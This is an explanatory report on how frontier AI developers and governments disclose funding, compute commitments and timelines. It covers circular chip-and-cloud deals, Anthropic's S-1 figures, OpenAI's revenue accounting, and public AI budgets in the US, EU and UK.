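# Disclosure of funding and timelines for advanced AI development

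## What counts as funding, a timeline and disclosure

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. There are only a few. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, sell access to their models and rely heavily on outside money. Google and Meta pay for their AI work largely from advertising income. The rocket company SpaceX owns the Grok models. One of the best-known Chinese developers is DeepSeek, which S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) lists among the national champions that Beijing subsidises. Outsiders can learn far more about some of these organisations than others, partly because different laws apply to listed companies, private companies and ministries.

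The work is expensive because of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training a large model keeps many thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, and many of the experiments along the way never become a product. Serving customers takes more chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Many of the chips come from one American designer, Nvidia, and many of the data centres belong to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out compute. A developer's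 finances are therefore hard to separate from those of its suppliers.

### The sums behind a headline

Funding is money or computing power that someone supplies to a developer. It can be equity (an investor buys shares), debt, customer revenue, a government grant, or credits that the developer can spend only with a particular cloud company.

Money raised is what investors paid for new shares. Valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares, not just the new ones. If investors pay $10 billion for 2% of a company, its valuation is $500 billion, but it has raised only $10 billion that it can spend. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion by early June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but most of that increase was not money the company raised.

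Revenue is what customers pay. AI companies often quote it as a run rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company is well above its revenue over the past year. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, such as buildings and chips, and accountants spread its cost over several years. A developer that rents its compute may have little capital expenditure while its cloud supplier has a great deal. Adding the developer's rent to the supplier's construction costs counts the same data centre twice.

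Professional analysts also compare sums that cover different periods. In February 2026 S&P Global compared OpenAI's infrastructure commitments, which it estimated at over $1 trillion, with the company's annual revenue of $20 billion, "a mere 2%" of the total. But the commitments cover ten years. Spread evenly, they come to about $100 billion a year, which is still a very large five times the revenue, rather than fifty.

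A commitment is a promise to pay later, and the first thing to check is whether the payer can cancel it. SpaceX's S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agreements under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, or roughly $44 billion in total. Either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so on those terms Anthropic is bound at any given time to pay only a little under $4 billion.

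Other contracts are more binding. In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Sean (2026), a small newsletter, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. Dates also matter, since less than 8% of the $900.9 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) falls in the first twelve months, according to that article.

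Companies also make commitments that may never cost them anything. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of obligations at seven large technology companies that do not appear on their books as debt. Over $1 trillion of this is signed leases that have not started. The rest consists of take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for capacity even if it leaves it idle, and residual value guarantees, under which a company pays only if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount. Fed Governor Michael Barr described the total as a "potential maximum nominal value", and the Fed warns against comparing it directly with debt. The $3 trillion should not be read as cash on its way into AI, but it still matters because some of these companies will owe money under contracts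 that are not included in their debt.

### A circular deal in round numbers

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer. The developer spends the money renting compute from a cloud company, which then spends it on chips from the chipmaker.

| Payment | Who reports it | What goes into the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker to developer | Developer | $10 billion raised |
| Developer to cloud company | Cloud company | $10 billion of revenue |
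| Cloud company to chipmaker | Chipmaker | $10 billion of revenue |

A reader who adds these up gets $30 billion of AI business. Only $10 billion ever moved, and it finished where it started.

Every one of the reports is accurate, and the exchange was real. The developer has had its compute, the cloud company has its chips, and the chipmaker has in effect swapped chips for shares. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker has spent a net $3 billion and owns a stake it bought for $10 billion. Its accountants record the stake as an asset and the chips as a sale, so the loop adds $7 billion of gross profit even though no customer outside it has paid anything. The chipmaker does well out of the shares if the developer thrives, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses the value of the stake and a source of orders at the same time.

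In practice, some of the money leaves the loop, because the cloud company has to pay for land, electricity and staff. The company also usually buys the chips before the rent comes in, and the rent arrives over years. The matching transactions are therefore reported in different quarters, mixed in with other business, and an outsider has little hope of pairing them up.

A real example dates from November 2025. Nvidia was to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as Fortune (2025) reported. The headline figures total $45 billion, not counting the chips that Microsoft buys from Nvidia to fill the order. The arrangement is only partly circular, because even if both investors pay in full, their $15 billion covers half of the Azure bill. The rest has to come from Anthropic's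 customers or other backers, and the money from customers is the part that indicates demand.

Observers disagree about how much this matters. Fortune (2025) pointed out, in a September article on analysts' fears of an AI bubble, that suppliers in many industries lend to their customers. The German broadcaster DW quotes Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, who sees no systemic risk to the industry because companies like Nvidia and Microsoft are financially so strong. The European Central Bank (ECB) is more worried. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. Both can be right, because Slijkerman is addressing whether the big suppliers would survive a developer's failure, while the ECB is addressing how much an outsider can infer from their sales. A supplier's financial strength doesn't make its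 sales easier to interpret.

A loop can also form around a guarantee, before any cash moves. Chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies buy with loans and pledge as security, and they often own shares in those companies too, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed's findings for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In July 2026 Nvidia was reportedly considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio, as well as financing for $350 billion of chips (Axios, *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, 2026). Such a guarantee would be reported as $250 billion, though Nvidia might never have to pay any of it.

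### Announced money and spent money

The best-known circular deal of 2025 also shows how much an announced sum can differ from the sum spent. On September 22, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. They had signed a letter of intent, which states what the parties hope to agree and usually leaves both free to withdraw. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of data-centre capacity into use, with at least ten gigawatts planned. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The payments had no schedule separate from construction.

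Press reports soon dropped some of the qualifications. Within a week Fortune wrote that Nvidia "is investing $100 billion", and in October Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025) kept the "as much as" but said Nvidia had agreed to invest. In December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that the two companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Two months later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters "It was never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). By February 20 the companies had replaced the framework with a $30 billion share purchase, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

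In September 2025, the announced value of Nvidia's deal was up to $100 billion, but none of that was a binding commitment and none had been spent. Nvidia did spend $58.1 billion on other companies' stock over nine months, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Government totals also need to be broken down. The European Union's €200 billion for AI, for instance, combines €150 billion from a private initiative with €50 billion that comes largely from public sources, according to *Beyond the AI Hype*, a study by the European think tank CFG.

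### Forecasts, targets and schedules

A timeline is a date, or a range of dates, by which a developer expects or plans to reach a stated capability. People use the word for different things. If the head of a laboratory says that AI able to do a scientist's job will arrive by 2028, that might be a forecast, an honest guess that takes into account rivals' work as well as the laboratory's own. It might be a target, which the laboratory may have picked partly to motivate staff or impress investors. Or it might be based on a schedule, in which the laboratory has booked the chips, contracted for the power and hired the people for a training run that begins next March.

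Schedules are the best evidence of what a developer intends, because a developer that falls behind schedule loses money on chips it still has to pay rent for. A developer that makes a wrong forecast loses some credibility, and one that misses a target often loses less than that. But while a company can schedule a training run, what the finished model will be able to do remains a forecast until someone tests it.

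The wording of an announcement is a poor guide to which kind it is. Nvidia and OpenAI described their first gigawatt as scheduled for the second half of 2026, but in December 2025 they still had no final contract. As far as Nvidia's investment was concerned, the date was a target. Stargate, a plan that OpenAI and its partners announced for up to $500 billion of data centres over four years, also began as a target, though parts of it have since been contracted and are being built. CFG's conclusion that AI could transform society "within years rather than decades" is a forecast, which can be made without reserving any chips.

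Data centre leases contain information about both funding and timelines. A company that signs a lease in 2026 for a data centre it will occupy in 2028 takes on a financial commitment and also reveals, to anyone who can read the contract, roughly when it expects to need that much compute.

### Disclosure, confidential reporting and verification

Disclosure is the release of information by the party that holds it, either to the public or confidentially to an authority such as a financial regulator or a security agency. The same document can be disclosed confidentially first and publicly later. For example, US rules let a company submit a draft S-1 to the SEC in private. In June 2026, Fortune noted that details of Anthropic's share offering would stay confidential until its S-1 became public, which happened on October 26.

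Verification is separate from disclosure and means checking the disclosed information against evidence that the discloser does not control. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The filing is still valuable because American securities law penalizes false statements in it and outside auditors examine the annual accounts. But the company pays those auditors, and they audit its past accounts, not its plans.

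The $100 billion letter is a hard test for all of this. The public disclosure was generous by the standards of private business, giving the maximum sum, the condition for payment and a date for the first gigawatt on the first day. But while a lawyer would gather from the phrase "letter of intent" that Nvidia could probably walk away, most readers would not, and they could have overestimated the committed funding by $100 billion without anyone lying to them. Had the companies shown the letter to a regulator in confidence, the regulator could have established in September what investors heard from Kress in December, but the public would have learned nothing more. Verification would have required other evidence, such as bank records, OpenAI's register of shareholders, or a visit to the building sites, since Nvidia was to invest as the gigawatts were deployed.

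### Who wants to know

Investors want the information so that they can value what they own. In the speech that Lichtenberg reports, Barr said that opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because people who cannot tell where the risk is sell everything near it. Financial regulators have the same worry on a larger scale. By the Fed's count, America's biggest banking groups have nearly $1 trillion of loans and other exposures to big technology companies, data-centre developers, and the lenders and utilities around them. The ECB calls AI financing opaque and blames interlocking ownership and mutual promises to buy and lend. On November 26, 2026, the Bank of England said that the scale and breadth of the borrowing were making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

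Rival states care more about a competitor's pace than about its risk of default. Its chip orders and opening dates help them judge how strong it will be in two years and whether they still have time to respond. Governments are also becoming investors in the industry. S&P Global notes that the United States paid $8.9 billion for a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A state may therefore be a regulator, backer and competitor at once.

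Citizens have money at stake whether or not they chose to, since the Fed found that life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskier data-centre debt. They also pay for the public programmes. For many of them, the dates will matter more than the sums, because a school system or legislature that expects a capability in ten years will have very little time to prepare if it arrives in two.

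## What AI companies reveal about their money

When Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion in the spring of 2026, the company had never published its accounts. This broke no rule, because American securities law requires a company to publish its finances when it sells shares to the public or when enough people own its shares, and neither test depends on the company's valuation.

### How a very large company stays private

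The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register any sale of securities with the SEC unless an exemption applies. AI developers rely on the exemption for private placements, which are sales to selected investors. Under Rule 506 of the SEC's Regulation D, a company can raise any amount this way from "accredited" investors, mostly institutions and people with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. The company files a short notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the amount sold and the number of investors, but not the investors' names. It contains no financial statements, and the company can tick "Decline to Disclose" instead of giving a revenue range. The investors usually see far more, under confidentiality agreements.

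A company that never sells shares to the public may still have to publish accounts if it has too many shareholders. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to a company with more than $10 million of assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, which helped push Google and Facebook to go public. Congress then raised the limit and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay.

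A "holder of record" is a name on the company's register, and a vehicle that pools money from several hundred people normally appears there once. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a fund that has $134 million of exposure to Anthropic, about 18% of its assets, through such a vehicle. A developer can therefore stay below 2,000 holders while many thousands of people have money in it.

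In 2012, Congress allowed smaller companies, called "emerging growth companies", to submit a draft S-1 privately. SEC staff extended the option to all companies in 2017. Anthropic needed that extension because its revenue was too high to qualify as an emerging growth company, and that box is empty on the cover of its S-1. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

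Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 registration statement to the SEC on June 1, 2026. In a notice of a few sentences that day, the company said it had not yet set a price or a number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). The S-1 became public on October 26, 147 days after the draft was submitted, and trading began 24 days later, on November 19.

### Laboratories inside larger groups

Even a listed company does not have to disclose what its AI laboratory costs. Alphabet, Google's parent, publishes audited accounts every year, but not separate ones for Google DeepMind. American accounting rules require a group to report its results by the segments that its top decision-maker uses to run it. Alphabet's segments are Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets. It reports the cost of developing its general AI models outside these segments, in a line called "Alphabet-level activities" that also includes philanthropy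 and some shared legal and personnel costs.

DeepMind's British company files accounts, as the UK requires private companies to do. But its revenue comes mainly from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research at a price set within the group. The accounts also leave out what Google spends on AI elsewhere.

SpaceX disclosed much more under the same American rules. It merged with xAI, the developer of Grok, early in 2026 and published its S-1 in May. TechYes (2026) reported that, according to the filing, AI accounted for $12.7 billion of SpaceX's capital expenditure in 2025, about 61% of the total.

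The filing also revealed that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported. Anthropic had no duty to publish anything at the time, but a private company's contract terms can become public when the other party has to file. The passage that Willison quotes also names Grok 5, a model then in training, and the data centre where SpaceX was training it.

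### Piecing together Anthropic's finances

For most of 2026, the best documents about Anthropic's finances came from its suppliers and investors. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's quarterly report recorded $8.0 billion of convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and an option to invest up to $5 billion more. It also mentioned a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute.

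In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for the source of this money in later disclosures and identified nearly $50 billion of debt. About $35 billion of that debt was for Google's TPU chips, and the chip company Broadcom had conditionally backed much of the $35 billion in case Anthropic stopped paying.

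Adding up what Anthropic owed was harder. A tally by inter.capital of what was public by June reached about $145 billion, made up of at least $100 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $45 billion to SpaceX. The tally also listed a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity but gave no price for it, so the total excludes it.

Other estimates were higher. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), published on September 6, found more than $180 billion in Anthropic's own announcements. An anonymous write-up, Claude Financials' *Private Company Research Note*, reported more than $330 billion, which suggests that $145 billion was low even for its time. I would not rely on an anonymous note for the exact figure, but such a wide spread reflects how little Anthropic had confirmed.

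In late September, Reuters saw the confidential draft. According to its report, which KSL carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over about a decade. The amounts for each partner, in billions of dollars, show where the earlier tally fell short.

| Partner | inter.capital's tally | Leaked draft | Likely reason for the difference |
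|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | no price public | 161.2 | silence, perhaps with some newer leases |
| Google | no price public | 111.1 | silence |
| Amazon | 100 or more | 110.0 | a rounded figure in public |
| SpaceX (xAI) | up to 45 | up to 84.5 | further contracts after May |
| Microsoft | not counted | 31.4 | the tally missed a public deal |
| AMD | not counted | over 20 | unclear |
| Total | about 145 | about 518 | |

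Google and Broadcom account for $272 billion of the $373 billion gap, so undisclosed prices can explain at most 73% of it. The period covered by the Google commitment starts in April 2026, so the contract probably existed when inter.capital made its calculation, but Anthropic may have signed some of the Broadcom leases over the summer. New SpaceX contracts explain about 11% of the gap. The Microsoft deal accounts for another 8% and had been public since November 2025 at a round $30 billion.

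An estimate based on the Amazon deal would have been far too low. Amazon's $100 billion was for up to five gigawatts, or about $20 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 3.5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom would have cost $70 billion, roughly a quarter of the sum in the draft.

The leaked total also combines binding commitments with ones that are easier to cancel. About 80% of it was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, and the first three large items in that category, together with Microsoft's, add up to $413.7 billion. Most of the remainder is Anthropic's commitment to SpaceX, most of which Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice.

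### Several totals from one filing

After publication, reports gave different totals. On October 26, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a total between $542 billion and $567 billion. Two days later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave roughly $800 billion, as did *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The difference is close to the size of Anthropic's minimum payments to the three big cloud companies, so Forlini's total may exclude them, though the match could be a coincidence. According to EconoTimes, a November 10 amendment listed $900.9 billion for all purchase and lease obligations, up from $895.4 billion in an earlier filing.

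Some of the rise since the leak is new business. According to Sean's figures from the amended filing, the minimum owed to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and the minimum owed to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. The maximum under the SpaceX contracts rose to $120.5 billion. Together these changes add about $60 billion.

Much of the rest seems to come from counting more agreements. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by June 30 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. If these include the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, about $160 billion of other leases already existed in June but were not included in the six-partner total. Forlini also describes $125.2 billion of rent under Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners build and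 manage data centres for the company. She dates those agreements from about September 30, but they may overlap with the June leases.

The November total is $383 billion higher than the leaked one. About $60 billion of the difference is clearly new, and up to $160 billion may come from a change of definition. The published figures are not detailed enough to divide the rest cleanly. The leaked total covered about ten years, whereas the November total runs to 2045. Anthropic expects to incur only about half of the November total, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030.

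Anthropic's commitments probably grew much less between June and November than the reported figures suggest. The reported total rose about sixfold, from $145 billion to $900.9 billion, in two jumps. Most of the first jump came from commitments that were already known but had no published dollar value, and much of the second may come from counting more kinds of contract.

### What the S-1 settled

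The filing allowed outsiders to test some of Anthropic's own claims. AllMind quotes a run rate of $47 billion that the company stated in May. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion annualized, so the claim was sound. Run rates were less helpful for 2025. Claude Financials estimated a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of that year, but revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion. The two numbers are compatible because Anthropic's sales were growing so fast.

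Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025 and described the company as burning cash. The $42 billion figure needed more explanation, because the operating loss, which is closer to what the business itself lost, was $8.06 billion.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain a similar gap in the 2026 figures. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104.0 billion, but its operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Convertible notes and similar contracts accounted for $94.3 billion of the net loss. As the valuation rose, the shares that Anthropic owed to the noteholders became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

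Anthropic's cash position may have surprised people more. Before the S-1 was public, PitchBook (2026) described $126.8 billion of total capital as "deployed". By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A rival estimating how long Anthropic could keep spending would have reached very different answers from these two descriptions.

The S-1 exhibits also contain investors' terms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Broadcom's notes, worth up to $42 billion, pay Anthropic's rent on chips, so Broadcom is lending Anthropic money to pay for equipment that Broadcom supplies. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, and at that rate a debt doubles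 in about eight years. No outsider could have worked out the cost of this arrangement from Anthropic's announcements.

Even audited companies publish with a delay. The October 26 version covered only the period through June 30, so its latest quarter was Anthropic's first with an operating profit, $974 million. Some critics suspected the company of hiding its third quarter. Mowshowitz thought this unrealistic, since Anthropic had had only 26 days to prepare full statements, and he expected the results to appear in the next amendment.

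They arrived a week later and showed an operating loss of $567 million. Strauss and O'Reilly attribute the change mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Before the amendment, Bloomberg had reported an "adjusted" operating margin of 11% for the same quarter. Adjusted figures exclude costs that a company regards as unrepresentative, which in this case turned a loss into a profit.

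### What the S-1 leaves out

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the filing does not show how much Anthropic earns through each company or pays it. As of November 3, Anthropic had also not filed its contracts to buy computing power from these companies, although SEC rules require companies to file any contract on which their business substantially depends. Filing the contracts might not reveal the prices, because companies can black out terms that are both immaterial and treated as confidential.

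The S-1 also omits token volumes. A token is a small piece of text or other data that a model processes, and Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token. Without the volumes, outsiders can't calculate the revenue or cost per token, or tell whether Anthropic is growing because customers use more or because they pay more per token. The filing also doesn't show how much of the contracted computing capacity suppliers have delivered, or how much of it is in use. This limits what both investors and rivals can learn, since a five-gigawatt contract provides no capacity for training until the chips are running.

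The split between research and serving customers is unclear because the reported totals for the first half of 2026 conflict. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for customers, a total of $12.1 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a single, much lower sum for the same six months. Forlini's second-quarter figure of $5.6 billion, combined with the 64% increase over the first quarter that Strauss and O'Reilly report, implies about $9 billion for the half, which fits the lower total. Either the two totals measure different things or one of them is wrong, so the four-to-one ratio deserves some caution until they are reconciled.

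The cost of a single model also cannot be calculated from a six-month total. Anthropic works on several models at once, and some of its computing goes into experiments that lead nowhere. Including a share of those failures in a model's cost is a matter of choice, and different choices could make the figure several times larger or smaller.

Outsiders can see only the outline of future training plans. Forlini's breakdown lists $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 and 2027 and another $125 billion to $150 billion that start between 2028 and 2031. These dates indicate when Anthropic expects to have more compute, but the company can use the same chips to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

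### OpenAI's revenue correction

OpenAI remains private, and the public knows its finances mostly through leaks and the company's own announcements. Parekh notes that OpenAI had also filed a draft by June 2026 but is now expected to list in 2027. The SEC may have had OpenAI's accounts for months without the public seeing them.

In September 2026, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that the figure was about $20 billion too high. According to sources, the $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, which is how Anthropic counts its own partner sales.

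Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company passes $30 on to the developer. If the developer reports gross revenue, it records $100 and counts the other $70 as a cost. If it reports net revenue, it records $30, and its profit is the same. Under American accounting rules, the choice depends on who controls the service before it reaches the customer, so two developers with different contracts can correctly report similar sales differently.

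The choice between the two OpenAI figures affects which company seems to be ahead. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion comes to $68 billion a year, which is about equal to OpenAI's $70 billion figure but more than a third above the $50 billion one. If the sources are right about the method, $70 billion is the like-for-like figure. Outsiders cannot convert Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's basis because the S-1 omits the payments to each cloud partner.

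Journalists had no filing to check the September figure against. OpenAI's investors may have had better information, and American law forbids misleading them even in a private sale, but that protection does not extend to people reading the news.

### Listed and private developers in China

China has a similar divide. Zhipu and MiniMax, two developers of large models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Listing required them to publish prospectuses with several years of audited accounts, and they must now report annual and half-year results to shareholders. Hong Kong prospectuses also show how much a company depends on its largest customers and suppliers.

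DeepSeek, which is better known abroad than either, has no such duty. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose founder also controls DeepSeek. Private Chinese companies file annual reports with the market regulator, but they can choose whether to make their assets, revenue and profit public. If DeepSeek receives the state subsidies that S&P Global describes, its accounts would be a natural place to look for them, but they are not public.

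The best-known figure that DeepSeek has voluntarily disclosed is the cost of training its V3 model. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" of December 2024 gives it as about $5.6 million, which covers only the final training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips, and excludes earlier research and experiments. Many readers still took it for the cost of the whole model. Zhipu and MiniMax are less well known, but outsiders know more about their spending.

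### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic comparison of what developers disclose is an annual scorecard that began at Stanford University. Researchers score each company on 100 indicators, using the information it makes public. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

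Part of that fall may reflect a harder test, because the 2025 edition revised the indicators and added companies. The researchers still regard the fall as a reversal of the progress they reported in 2024. They also found that five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, all ranked in the middle. They attribute this to big companies wanting to avoid an embarrassing rank but having little reason to aim for a high one.

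Very little of this concerns money. In the first two editions, the indicators closest to it covered how much compute a developer had used for training, who owned the hardware and how much data labellers were paid. None covered the developer's investors, payment commitments or revenue. A developer could therefore score well without naming any investors, and Anthropic's S-1, though hundreds of pages long, would probably have added few points to the company's score.

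## What governments reveal about their AI spending

Most governments have to publish a budget because legislatures vote on public money. This ought to make them easier to study than private companies, but they budget by ministry and programme rather than by technology. A health agency that funds a cancer study using machine learning records a grant for cancer research, and someone else has to decide afterwards whether it was AI spending.

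### The United States

The United States comes closest to an official total. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, reports that the federal budget for fiscal year 2025 set aside $11.2 billion for research on AI and information technology combined. Recorded Future puts the non-military portion at $7.33 billion, although subtracting the military amounts it lists would leave about $7.8 billion. Agencies label only $2.8 billion as AI, whether AI is a project's main subject or one part of it.

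The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts awards instead of budgets. It found that agencies committed about $5.9 billion to AI in 2024, including $5.05 billion in grants. The Defense Department committed about $0.7 billion of the total, so civilian agencies committed a little over $5 billion, nearly twice what agencies label as AI. Medicine probably explains much of the difference. The health department made about 42% of the grants by value, and a search of award descriptions may count a hospital study that uses a model to read scans as AI even if no official labelled it that way. The median grant was $304,000, which would pay for very little frontier training.

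Military figures vary even more. By its own count, the Pentagon asked Congress for $841 million for AI in fiscal 2021. Bloomberg Government, a data service, put the request at $5.0 billion because it counted research programmes in which AI was only one element. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems", most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Comparing this with the $841 million would suggest sixteenfold growth in five years, but much of that would be the cost of airframes and hulls.

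The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined whether the Pentagon knew what AI work it was funding. In February 2022 it reported that the department had at least 685 AI projects as of April 2021. That first inventory covered only unclassified projects in the research and procurement budgets, so it left out classified work and anything the armed forces paid for out of running costs. In March 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon had no roadmap for completing the inventory. In December 2023 it added that the department had not defined its AI workforce and so could not count it.

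The intelligence agencies publish less. US law requires the government to disclose one total for the national intelligence programme, which was $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024. There is no public breakdown to show how much of that went to AI.

Some direct payments to frontier developers are public. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million would equal less than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

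### Searching grants for AI

Agencies label research differently, so the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried a method that didn't rely on the labels. For a 2021 paper, its analysts searched descriptions of individual research projects from funding agencies in several countries for AI terms. Such a search includes some projects that merely mention AI and misses others that describe it in different words. These errors rarely cancel out when AI is a small part of the research being searched.

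Suppose an agency makes 10,000 grants, of which 500 are for AI. A search for AI grants finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It returns 450 true cases and 475 false ones, so it overstates the number of AI grants by 85% despite classifying about 95% of all grants correctly. Cutting the rate of false flags to 1% would reduce the overstatement to 9%.

Counting AI grants is also easier than counting the money spent on AI. If one of five tasks in a $1 million project involves AI, the AI spending might be $1 million or $200,000, and the grant description rarely gives the split. Countries that pay research institutes a lump sum, as France and Germany often do, have fewer grant descriptions to search.

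The OECD called its work a proof of concept. The method is better for tracking AI's share of research over time than for estimating the total, because a constant error distorts a trend less. But even the trend has become less reliable since ChatGPT's release, because applicants now have more reason to mention AI whatever they are studying.

Stanford HAI handles a similar problem with long contracts by counting only the money that an agency commits after AI first appears in the record of an award. If an agency adds an AI task in the eighth year of a ten-year computing contract, the total excludes money committed in the first seven years.

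### The European Union

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's budget, published a special report on AI in May 2024. The auditors compared the European Commission's 2018 and 2021 plans with what the Commission and the member states had done since. The EU's main target was €20 billion a year of public and private investment over the 2020s. The auditors considered the investment targets vague and outdated because they had not changed since 2018 and did not specify what each member state should contribute.

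The auditors found that the Commission had increased its spending on AI research but had not attracted much more private co-financing. It also lacked an adequate system for monitoring what the investments achieved. The gap between American and European AI investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. The €200 billion that the EU announced in 2025 is even harder to audit, because the Commission does not control the private share.

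Stanford HAI's totals for American and European public spending on AI are not directly comparable. It reports $20.4 billion for the United States from 2013 to 2024 and $3.7 billion for the European countries it tracks, including Britain. The American total includes $15.9 billion of grants, while the European total excludes grants because the data are not systematically available. For contracts and similar agreements alone, the totals are $4.6 billion for the United States and $3.7 billion for the European countries.

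The European sum is the less reliable of the two. Many European awards are framework agreements, which set a maximum that public bodies may spend over several years. The records also often omit how long an award lasts. The American figures count money the government is legally obligated to pay. Stanford HAI presents the two sets separately for this reason, but its chapter highlights list them one after the other.

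### The United Kingdom

British government announcements about AI often consist mostly of private investment. In January 2025 the UK Government announced that three companies, Vantage Data Centres, Nscale and Kyndryl, had committed £14 billion to AI infrastructure and would create 13,250 jobs, in addition to £25 billion from an earlier investment summit. The plan for an "AI growth zone" in Lanarkshire combined £8.2 billion of private investment with £5 million from the state, or about £1,640 of private money for every £1 of public money, according to Morning Star's *Renewables case for AI data centres built on 'bunk'*.

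The Guardian investigated such pledges in March 2026. *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), an account of the findings in the trade publication Capacity, quotes the newspaper's phrase "phantom investments". The Guardian argued that some facilities might not be new investments and that some promised jobs were unaccounted for. It also found that the planned site for a supercomputer was a scaffolding yard. In July it reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site of its Stargate UK project before announcing it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

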